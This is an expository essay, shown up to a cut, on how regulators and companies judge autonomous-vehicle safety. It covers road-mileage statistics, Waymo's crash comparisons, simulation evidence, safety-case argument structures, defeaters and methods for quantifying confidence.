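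Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing brings diminishing returns because faults that show up often are found and removed early, leaving those that seldom show up. In test data from a command-and-control system, nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold increase in the average time to the next failure. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

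Standards writers knew these results well. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, although another part of the same standard recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Driving to safety

Testing would take a long time even for cars, although road deaths are much more frequent than the failures aviation worries about. In 2013, human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover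 that distance.

That only shows that the vehicles are no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure the vehicles' fatality rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% lower than the human rate.

| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
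| The vehicle's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the vehicles are 20% better and that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting it. If they are only 5% better on deaths, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses a lower confidence level, 50%, for components. At that level the 275 million miles would fall to 64 million, but a car exactly as deadly as the average driver would pass half the time.

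RAND's *Driving to Safety* concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that the human benchmark changes over time. American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a vehicle that only matched them that year would have been well behind human drivers by 2013.

In December 2025, Derek Jones, a software researcher, called one of these calculations silly on a mailing list for safety engineers because it assumed only 100 vehicles. He argued that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculation concerned evidence for allowing mass operation, not whether a fleet already in mass operation has proved safe enough. A company needs approval before it can put 100,000 driverless cars on the road.

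### Waymo's 271 million miles

Some companies got approval and kept driving. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is about 200 times as many miles as Google's test fleet had driven in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities.

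| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and official mileage data for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It counts its own crashes whoever was at fault.

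Waymo publishes 95% confidence intervals as error bars. Its rates imply about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Allowing for chance variation in the count of 182, the true reduction is between roughly 79% and 85%. The interval for serious crashes is wider, roughly 85% to 99%, because there were only about three, against 58 for human drivers. Both ranges are far from zero, so chance cannot explain the difference.

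The evidence is less settled for individual types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. They had 9 head-on collisions that set off an airbag, against 13 for human drivers, a gap that could easily be chance. The EU regulation requires that a vehicle not increase risk in any safety-relevant scenario, and even Waymo's record has too little data to show that for every type of crash.

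The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently found a similar result. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the cars crashed 4% more often, but the sample was small.

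### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed for 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the national rate.

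Whether a death counts as a failure can also be disputed. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas is outside the five cities Waymo analyses. But if a test counts deaths regardless of fault, as Waymo does with injuries, one such death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. If the test takes fault into account, somebody has to judge who was to blame.

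The European limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is even harder to show by driving alone. It requires 30 million hours at 95% confidence, and 271 million miles at 25 miles per hour takes just under 11 million, about a third of that. Even the most experienced robotaxi company in the United States has not yet driven enough to show it.

### Why the miles may not count

The formula assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Strigini agrees that this is normally false but defends the calculation as a best case, because a claim that fails even when every mile is counted is overoptimistic.

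Software changes all the time, but Waymo pools the miles from every release because dividing them would weaken the statistics. Suppose, with invented figures, that one release drives 24 million miles before the next replaces it. If it were as dangerous as a human driver, it should have about five crashes with serious injuries, and the chance of seeing none would be under 1%, so this is quite a good test for serious injuries. But a release as deadly as the average driver nationally would have a 77% chance of being replaced before anyone died.

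Waymo applies its own acceptance criteria before each release to decide whether it is safe enough, and uses its crash record only afterwards, to check that the process works. The FAA is in a similar position when it approves a new airliner. Strigini points out that the agency knows most large airliners have had low accident rates, but has to decide whether the new type will be one of the exceptions.

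It is also difficult to predict how safe a system will be in new places. In 2026 Waymo was preparing to run without safety drivers in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and was adapting its system to a new Hyundai car. Unlike Denver, the five cities in its analysis have no appreciable snowfall. Results also differ among those five cities, with 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. Both reductions are large, so an approver in Tampa has good reason to be optimistic, but can't use these results to determine how large the reduction would be there.

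The analysis also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has few freeway miles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an October 2025 crash that began when a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

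Even if that crash had happened on a city street, Waymo's comparison would include it only if one of the vehicles had touched the Waymo. Waymo counts only crashes with contact because police data leave out vehicles that nobody hit, so counting them only for Waymo would be unfair. Still, a car that stops in a bad place can cause a crash without being in it, and Understanding AI found this kind of mistake most often. In its review of 78 serious Waymo crashes, other vehicles had hit the Waymo from behind in 48, and the few errors by Waymo's software were almost always excessive caution.

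Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

### Compared with which drivers?

The human benchmark needs as much scrutiny as the miles driven. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes in the United States are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. This difference is larger than the whole margin for chance in the confidence interval, which leaves out uncertainty in the correction because Waymo could not easily calculate it. The serious-injury and airbag figures are not corrected for underreporting, so they probably slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

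The choice of outcome can matter more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes for Waymo but 55% fewer police-reported crashes, and a company could honestly quote either number.

All these benchmarks include drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that tested the effect of old cars. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. Sober, attentive drivers are harder to compare with, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The legal standard in Britain and the UN regulations is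 a competent and careful driver, and no crash database contains a crash rate for such drivers.

### Borrowing miles from a simulator

Kalra and Paddock listed simulation and scenario tests among the ways to supplement driving. Both save time by skipping uneventful miles. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars once every 100,000 miles, and a developer wants to show that its vehicle hits such a pedestrian less than once every ten million miles. The vehicle must then hit fewer than one in a hundred of these pedestrians. By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a collision would show this at 95% confidence. Meeting 300 such pedestrians on the road would take about 30 million miles, while a simulator could run the encounters in an afternoon.

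Butler and Finelli had examined this kind of shortcut. If a test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing to reach their target. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so the shortcut saves no time. A car's software also works continuously, and treating it as a system that faces a rare "demand" is a simplification that leaves out failures in ordinary driving, such as braking hard for no reason.

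The saving depends on several facts that the simulator cannot supply, including how often the encounter happens. If pedestrians step out every 20,000 miles, the true collision rate could be five times the claimed one. The 300 encounters must also vary as real ones do, in the pedestrian's speed, clothing and distance and in the light, because 300 copies of an easy case provide little more evidence than one.

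The simulated car also has to behave like the real one. Suppose that in one encounter out of 500, the simulator reports a safe stop where the real car would have hit somebody. The true collision rate is then at least one in 50 million miles, even if a billion simulated runs show no collisions. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that such errors are rarer than one in 500, the developer would have to stage 1,500 matched encounters on a test track and find no disagreement between the simulator and the real car.

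Engineers can learn more from each track test by comparing measurements instead of outcomes. If the real and simulated cars always stop within 30 centimetres of each other, and the simulated car always stops with two metres to spare, a collision is unlikely. This reasoning works for brakes and tyres, where a small change in conditions makes a small change in the result. Littlewood and Strigini warned that it does not work for software, because particular combinations of inputs can trigger a failure that similar inputs do not. A camera system may recognise a pedestrian in a hundred matched tests and miss one in a slightly different coat. Some simulators bypass the camera system by giving the driving software a perfect list of nearby objects, so their results don't show whether the car would have seen the pedestrian.

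A simulation also needs a believable model of other road users. When a developer replays a recorded trip with new software that brakes earlier, the driver behind still drives as recorded, although a real driver would have reacted. A simulation of the Gothenburg bus would need a tram with realistic following distances and a realistic driver.

The EU's 2022 regulation calls for evidence of a simulation toolchain's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Accuracy means how well the toolchain reproduces measured data, but the approver still has to decide how close the match must be.

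Finally, the list of scenarios must be nearly complete, and only real driving can show whether it is. If a fleet drives three million miles without meeting a new type of dangerous situation, the developer can be 95% confident that new types turn up less than once in a million miles. That much road testing is feasible before approval, although it cannot measure the death rate.

Simulation can compare a vehicle with an attentive driver, which the road record cannot. Before a release, Waymo compares its system's collision avoidance with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in their place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is the best available evidence on deaths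 in Waymo's case, but every crash in the set began with a human mistake, so the set cannot include crashes that only the software would cause.

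## How do different kinds of evidence add up to one judgement?

An approver usually has to judge several kinds of evidence together. Suppose the operator of a driverless shuttle claims that the shuttle will detect pedestrians on its route in time to stop. The operator submits 1,000 staged encounters on a test track, 10,000 simulated ones, and an engineering review of the design of the cameras and laser scanner. The track tests used the real shuttle but covered few situations. The simulator covered many more but used a model of the shuttle, and the design review produced no measurements. The approver has to reach one decision from these results, although they have no common unit.

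A safety case connects such evidence to the main claim through smaller claims. The claim about pedestrians might rest on claims that the shuttle detects them in daylight, at dusk, in rain and when parked cars hide them until the last moment. The operator would then support some of these with track results and others with simulator results. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for Dstl that have a similar structure for a learned sensor, with real and simulated trials in one branch and evidence from the sensor's development in another.

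### Assurance claim points

Every connection in a safety case is an assertion that could be wrong. For example, the track tests may have used an older version of the software, or the testers may have recorded a miss as a success. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed separating the safety argument, which covers only how the system controls its hazards, from a confidence argument, which gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. Engineers usually mixed the two, which made safety cases long and rambling, with material added "just in case".

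An assurance claim point connects the safety argument to a confidence argument. It is a small black square in the safety argument's diagram, placed on a link that needs its own confidence argument. The table applies the three types of link to the shuttle.

| Type of link | What the operator asserts | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, from smaller claims to a larger one | Detection in daylight, at dusk, in rain and behind parked cars covers the whole route | Nobody considered low winter sun |
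| Context, from a claim to background information | The list of pedestrian types suits this route | The list leaves out wheelchair users |
| Evidence, from a test result to a claim | 1,000 clean track encounters show timely detection in daylight | The dummies were all adult-sized |

For each claim point, the operator has to give grounds for believing the assertion, show that it looked for gaps in its knowledge, and explain why the remaining gaps are not a concern. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. It may be acceptable because evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the argument would still hold if the claim were wrong. In one of their examples, a word processor might have corrupted an insulin pump's design document. Nobody had reported such a defect in the word processor, and testing the finished pump would reveal any mismatch with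 the document, so they considered the deficit acceptable.

It is usually easier to show that test results are genuine than that they are relevant. Logs can prove that the shuttle completed 1,000 encounters while running the current software, but it is much harder to show that dummies pulled across a dry track resemble people on a shopping street.

When a deficit is too large, the operator can collect more evidence, add an independent source of it, change the design (for example, by adding a backup sensor), or restrict how the shuttle operates. No operator can eliminate every deficit, so Hawkins and colleagues would match the effort to the risk each one creates, much like the proposal for "as confident as reasonably practicable". Experts still have to estimate that risk. A claim point therefore helps the approver ask a precise question, but it doesn't set how much confidence is enough.

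Hawkins and colleagues use claim points throughout SACE, the York method for autonomous systems. Many of the method's ready-made arguments are confidence arguments about key documents, such as the description of the operating context and the list of hazardous scenarios. This emphasis suits systems that operate on streets, where an incomplete list of scenarios is a more likely weakness than a wrongly recorded test. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposes a similar marker, the operational claim point, to connect the design-time argument to arguments about safety in operation.

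Writing a confidence argument for every link in a large safety case may be impractical, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest starting with the links that matter most for reducing risk. The approver also has to check that choice, because a link without a confidence argument could be the weak one.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the support for it. A log of the shuttle failing to detect a child would rebut the claim about pedestrians. Testing with adult-sized dummies only undercuts the claim, since the shuttle might still detect children.

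Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method of removing defeaters called eliminative argumentation. The engineer starts by supposing that the shuttle fails to detect pedestrians, and lists the ways this could happen. The cameras might fail in glare, the scanner might miss dark clothing, or the software might discard anything that stands still. The engineer then tries to rule out each possibility with evidence, and accepts the safety claim only if none remains. This makes the engineer think about how the system could fail before collecting test passes.

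The method's weakness is that its list of defeaters may be incomplete. If nobody thinks of a person pushing a bicycle, the method can eliminate every listed defeater while that one remains. The result is therefore closer to "we know of no way in which it is unsafe" than to "it is safe". Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe arguments over lists of hazards in similar terms. Their own method, Assurance 2.0, adopts much of eliminative argumentation, and they cite reports of its successful use on real systems.

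Assurance 2.0's explicit rule for when to stop is that the justification must be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This does not require certainty. An approver can leave open whether the shuttle's scanner works in thick fog if the shuttle never runs in thick fog, because the answer would not change the decision. If fog could form halfway along the route, the same doubt would matter.

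The method also requires that, wherever possible, the smaller claims guarantee the larger one if they are true. For the shuttle, detection in four listed conditions guarantees detection on the whole route only if those conditions cover everything the shuttle will meet. The operator must therefore state this coverage as a claim and defend it. In an ordinary safety case, this assumption might go unnoticed.

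Evidence also has to distinguish a true claim from a false one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the design reviewers would approve 95% of good detectors and 80% of bad ones. An approver who was 90% sure of the detector before the review would be about 91% sure after it, so almost none of that confidence would come from the review. If 95% of good detectors and only 5% of bad ones would pass the track test, a pass would raise the same approver's confidence from 90% to above 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby use formulas to weigh evidence in this way, but recommend applying them informally and training judgement with numerical experiments.

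### Recording the doubts that remain

Under Assurance 2.0, the developer must refute a defeater, change the system or its argument, or accept the doubt as a residual risk and record the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the residual doubts by the risk they create:

- A significant doubt is above the threshold for concern by itself, so nobody may accept it as residual.
- A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together could exceed it. Ten might be acceptable and a hundred not.
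- Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even when there are many of them.

The total error rate matters because a shuttle's vision system might rarely misread any one kind of scene but still misread scenes quite often overall. It might also misread a single camera frame between two correct ones, with no effect on the driving. The approver needs to know which of these patterns the errors follow, and that can't be determined from a count of errors alone.

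Expert reviewers set the threshold for concern, and Bloomfield and Rushby hope historical data will eventually support the reviewers' judgement. They also want the assessor to finish by writing a "sentencing statement" that gives the reasons for the decision, the doubts explored and the evidence that could have disproved the claim. Someone who later disagrees can then see which judgement to challenge. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) extends their categories of doubt to safety cases for AI models.

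A long record of eliminated defeaters can mislead, because a developer can pad it with weak objections. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, giving its rationale, underlying assumptions and severity. This record is most useful for dismissed defeaters, because a reviewer can check why they were dismissed. For example, if the operator dismissed a doubt about children because the shuttle would avoid the school road, a change of route would reopen that doubt.

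Better records won't help much if the team only wants to confirm what it already believes. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists confirmation bias, assurance done after the fact and safety cases treated as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. He expects improving the process to help more than new notations and tools.

### Ten claims at 99%

None of these methods needs a number for the whole case, but an approver may want one, if only to compare two cases. Suppose the claim about pedestrians requires ten smaller claims to be true, and the approver is 99% sure of each. Whether or not the smaller claims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the ten 1% doubts, or 10%, so the approver can be at least 90% sure of all ten. If they are independent, the figure is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%.

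Independence makes little difference here because such small doubts seldom coincide. A common cause would make more difference, by raising confidence in the whole. If all ten claims could fail only through the same error in the map, they would be true or false together, and that confidence would be 99%.

The sum of the doubts grows quickly with the size of the case. Being 99% sure of meeting each of DO-178C's 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software would guarantee only 29% confidence of meeting them all. If the objectives were independent, the figure would be 49%. Bloomfield and Rushby tried an argument four levels deep, in which every step rested on four claims, with 99% confidence in each item at the bottom. Multiplying the confidences left 7% confidence in the top claim, and adding the doubts left none.

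These results are hard to reconcile with the record of airliners, whose software has to satisfy all those objectives and seldom causes accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the calculation doesn't account for how such systems handle errors. A flight-control computer repeats its calculations many times a second and corrects small errors in the next few cycles, and redundant units often mask a fault in one of them. A false claim in the safety case therefore need not lead to an accident.

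Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidences or summing doubts for general use, though they consider both appropriate for certain arguments. Their new method uses different formulas depending on how the claims relate. If the claims cover separate situations, it takes an average weighted by risk. If they support the same conclusion in different ways, confidence can rise as evidence accumulates.

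### Two lines of argument for one claim

Track tests and a design review might each support the whole claim about pedestrians. If an approver has 5% doubt based on the tests alone and 10% based on the review alone, and the two are independent, the claim lacks support only if both are misleading. The remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same figures for testing combined with automatic analysis of program code. If the review eliminates only concerns that the tests had already eliminated, confidence stays at 95%, as with the tests alone.

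So a second line of evidence helps more when it shares less with the first. The track tests, the simulator and the design review may all rely on the same list of pedestrian types. If that list leaves out wheelchair users, all the evidence has the same gap, and agreement between the results gives no reassurance about it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share an assurance deficit.

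Bloomfield and Rushby treat the independence of two lines of evidence as a claim with its own confidence level. In their example, the combined confidence falls from 99.5% to 89.5% when confidence that the lines are different enough is 90%. The stronger line alone gave 95%, so adding good evidence can lower an applicant's combined confidence under this formula. When this happens, the approver should use the cautious minimum from the same report, which is the confidence in the stronger line.

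Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian network in 2007 to examine how different kinds of evidence combine. The analyst draws a node for each uncertain fact, such as whether the software is correct or whether the test equipment works. Arrows show which facts influence others, and a table for each node gives its probabilities. When a test result comes in, a program updates all the probabilities. Unlike a simple sum, the network can show that two sets of results depend on the same test equipment.

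Their network modelled an idealised safety system, with statistical testing as one line of argument and software verification as the other. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second line cut the doubt left by the first to a third. But in some cases, an entirely favourable second line could lower confidence.

For example, suppose (the figures are invented) that the shuttle's detector is either good, missing one pedestrian in 10,000, or bad, missing one in 100, and that the approver considers these equally likely. One software tool scores both the track tests and the simulator runs, and there is a 1% chance that it is broken and records every encounter as a success. After the tool records 1,000 track encounters without a miss, the approver can be 98.9% sure that the detector is good. After it also records 10,000 simulated encounters without a miss, that confidence falls to 97.1%.

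Even a good detector should have missed about one pedestrian in 11,000 encounters, so a perfect record makes it more likely that the tool that records misses is broken. If it is, none of the clean results count as evidence. The approver can easily check by feeding the tool a few known misses to see whether it records them.

### Belief, disbelief and not knowing

An approver with strong evidence on both sides of a claim and an approver with no evidence might both give it a 50% probability. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by separating belief that the claim is true, belief that it is false, and a remainder that the evidence does not settle. For example, an approver could assign 80% to "the shuttle detects pedestrians in time" and leave 20% undecided, without implying that the shuttle has a 20% chance of failing.

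Dempster's rule combines belief from two independent sources of evidence. If the track tests and the simulator each give 80% belief that a claim is true and leave 20% undecided, the combined belief rises to 96% and only 4% stays undecided. Problems arise when the sources conflict. Suppose a design review replaces the simulator, giving 70% belief that the claim is false and leaving 30% undecided. The rule discards the 56% where the two sources contradict each other and rescales the rest to total 100%, which gives about 55% belief that the claim is true and 32% that it is false.

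The figure "55% belief" does not show that more than half of the combined evidence was in direct conflict. An engineer would want to know what the reviewers had found. Analysts have proposed other rules that treat conflict differently, but someone must choose the rule before seeing the result, or they could pick the one that gives the answer they want.

### Graydon and Holloway's test

Graydon and Holloway (2016), of NASA's Langley Research Center, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested whether such calculations can be trusted. They collected twelve proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or close relatives, and one used weighted averages. They reproduced each proposal's example where they could, then changed it and looked for an implausible result.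 Staying close to the originals made it harder for proposers to object that the technique had been misapplied.

Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. They could not test the other three, because two came without a worked example they could replicate and the third had one that did not suit the exercise.

The calculation often hid missing evidence or evidence against the claim. For example, if a shuttle's safety case covers twenty hazards, with 99% confidence about nineteen and no evidence about collisions with cyclists, a simple average is still 94%. An approver who looked only at the average might accept the shuttle. An average can also dilute an undesired test result, which safety engineers would normally investigate.

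Some results also depended on how broadly the analyst had defined the hazards. In the average above, the missing evidence about cyclists counts for a twentieth of the total. If the engineers had grouped everything into two hazards, it could count for half, even though the shuttle would be just as dangerous.

Graydon and Holloway also looked at the evidence that the techniques work, and found little. The strongest came from an experiment in which 31 master's students judged arguments on a five-point scale. When a student judged the same argument twice, the two judgements typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. The technique's answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 points, so it matched a student about as well as the students matched themselves, but nobody had shown that the students were right. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21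 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, but they had watched a presentation about it, which is poor grounds for judging accuracy.

### What the defenders reply

Bloomfield and Rushby suspected that the techniques failed because they tried to check whether the argument holds together and measure how strongly to believe it at the same time. Assurance 2.0 separates these tasks. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 examples, claims about separate hazards cover 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80%, which gives a weighted average of 90.5%. If the claim covering 10% of the risk had no support, the average would still be 82.5%. But the logical check comes first, and one unsupported claim fails the whole argument, so the approver would never reach the average.

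Their report concludes that the new method withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. This answers the objection about missing evidence, provided that the logical check detects the gap. It is still weaker evidence than the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway called for, because a technique can avoid every known absurd result and still be 20 points too optimistic.

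Such a study would be difficult. If a technique gives 97% confidence, about 3 in 100 comparable claims should turn out false, but few approvers see a hundred comparable systems, and the failures that matter may take years to appear. Weather forecasters can calibrate their probabilities because they learn every day whether it rained.

Another defence is that words are imprecise too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure. As a counterexample, they note that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster, although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

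Others have tried to build safeguards into the calculation. *Certus* (2025) describes a language in which assessors express confidence as fuzzy sets, so a claim can belong partly to one grade and partly to the next. Before calculating confidence, the software checks the assessor's formulas against twelve rules on how defeaters must affect it, but the assessor still chooses the starting values.

Confidence figures are most useful for comparing parts of one safety case. If removing the simulator results barely changes overall confidence, the operator may be paying for evidence that adds little. If changing one assumption about the scanner sharply lowers overall confidence, that assumption needs testing. These comparisons still work if every total is off by the same amount, but a pass mark such as 95% does not. Approvers therefore have little basis for refusing one shuttle at 94% and accepting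 another at 96%.

### When the detector has learned its task

Design evidence and test evidence can support each other in a stronger way than two lines of argument do. For software with a fixed design, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply two quantities:

probability of failure = probability that the system has a fault × probability that a faulty system fails

Early nuclear regulators seemed to presume that a protection system was faulty, so testing had to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted 90% confidence from the design evidence that there was no fault, testing would have needed to show only that a faulty system's failure probability was below 1 in 100. In this simplified calculation, the design evidence reduces the number of failure-free demands needed from about 3,000 to about 300, by the rule of three.

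No such reduction applies to a learned pedestrian detector, because it will miss some pedestrians, so the probability of a fault is effectively 1. A developer could claim instead that the misses are extremely rare, and a variant of Bloomfield and Rushby's model allows for this, but the approver would need grounds for that claim besides the tests. In conventional software those grounds come from understanding the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning.

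A safety case can give a learned component anywhere from no credit to full credit for careful training and testing. With no credit, the safety case depends on guards around the component. A driverless shuttle falls somewhere in between, because its guards would probably need machine learning too.

Components inside the vehicle can also share weaknesses. Two detectors from different suppliers may have been trained on the same public images and so miss the same people. In the *TIGARS* project notes, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) advise against assuming that failures are independent and recommend estimating the correlation from experimental data where possible. For the shuttle, that means running both detectors on the same encounters and counting how often both miss the same pedestrian.

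That count gives the approver one measured quantity. Other doubts about a learned detector, such as whether its training images resemble the route, have no obvious numerical measure. The templates for Dstl refer to a "calculus of confidence" for combining all of these, but in 2021 Bloomfield and colleagues called it very much a research topic. They expected many assessors to work qualitatively, addressing each defeater until it no longer raised significant doubt and then calling the confidence "adequate".

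## Who makes the call when no standard settles it, and how?

Once the assessors call their confidence "adequate", someone with authority over the vehicle must decide whether it may run. In the United States, no federal official approves a driverless car before sale, so much of this decision falls to the company. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo makes that decision. They all work for Waymo, so this is the company's own account.

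In 2020 Waymo said it decided approvals by examining the results from all its safety methods and applying "careful safety and engineering judgment". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) set out the theory behind Waymo's safety case. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds the criteria for a release and identifies the people who apply them. According to the paper, the company goes through this review before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles. The paper also acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to show that a vehicle is ready.

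### Twelve criteria

Waymo's twelve criteria fall roughly into three groups.

| Group | Criteria | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Whether engineers have found the hazards and weak points, reduced them, and shown that the system meets its requirements |
| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users; high-severity situations | How the new release will probably behave in traffic |
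| Handling of problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Whether staff have dealt with known bugs and risks, and can spot new ones in service |

Some criteria measure how thoroughly people have done their work, so a release that drives well in simulation can still look unready if its hazard analysis is incomplete. "Impeded progress" covers improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, especially near fast roads. A mistake of this kind led to the freeway crash on US 101. Reviewers also consider how often engineers are still discovering new high-severity situations, which helps show whether the list is nearly complete.

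To apply the criterion for predicted collision risk, analysts forecast how often the new release will crash. They collect collisions and near-collisions from testing and earlier releases, then simulate how those events could have turned out. For example, if a test driver braked to avoid a cyclist, a simulation can show whether the software would have hit the cyclist if the driver had not braked. They express the result as collisions per million miles at each severity level and compare it with an adjusted benchmark for human drivers. Reviewers then consider how confident they are in the difference, whether the release is better or worse than earlier ones, and how it handles particular kinds of encounter.

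Confidence in the difference can depend heavily on crash severity. Suppose, with invented figures, that the forecast covers ten million miles and contains 12 injury crashes and no serious ones. Allowing for chance, the true injury crash rate is between about 0.6 and 2.1 per million miles, well below the human rate of 3.77 in Waymo's comparison. But by the rule of three, the serious crash rate could be as high as 0.3 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21. Before allowing for simulator errors, the forecast is therefore enough to conclude that the system has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, but not that it has a lower serious crash rate.

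Waymo's collision avoidance tests use conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car running a red light. Waymo compares its system with a chosen benchmark, such as its model of an attentive driver. It rates the system as better than, worse than or the same as the benchmark in each scenario, based on whether a collision happens and how likely it is to injure someone. It then adds up the results for similar scenarios, and each group has a minimum passing score.

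In a group of 200 encounters with cyclists, a system might do better than the model driver in 30 and worse in 10. The group would show a clear gain, although the system may have hit several cyclists whom an attentive driver would have avoided. Waymo limits this offsetting by scoring encounters with other vehicles separately from those with pedestrians and cyclists. The tests also provide little evidence about conflicts that the car itself starts, so reviewers have to judge those from the collision forecast and the high-severity assessment.

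Risk management deals with gaps between what the car should do and what engineers expect it to do. Staff rate each gap by how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. If a risk is still above "very low" after they try to reduce it, it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline. The criterion requires somebody to review and approve each escalated issue, and staff to meet the deadlines. A release can therefore satisfy the criterion with some risks above "very low" if someone has taken responsibility for each one.

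### Targets first, results later

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle, so nobody can choose a pass mark to fit the results. Three tiers of staff take part, first in setting the targets and then in judging the release:

1. Each method has an owner, who recommends targets for it. During a review, the owner writes a report on the new release and presents it.
2. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff turns these recommendations into proposed targets. During a review, it weighs all the reports and drafts a recommendation on the release.
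3. The Safety Board approves the targets, with or without changes, and later decides on the release. It is accountable for the whole process.

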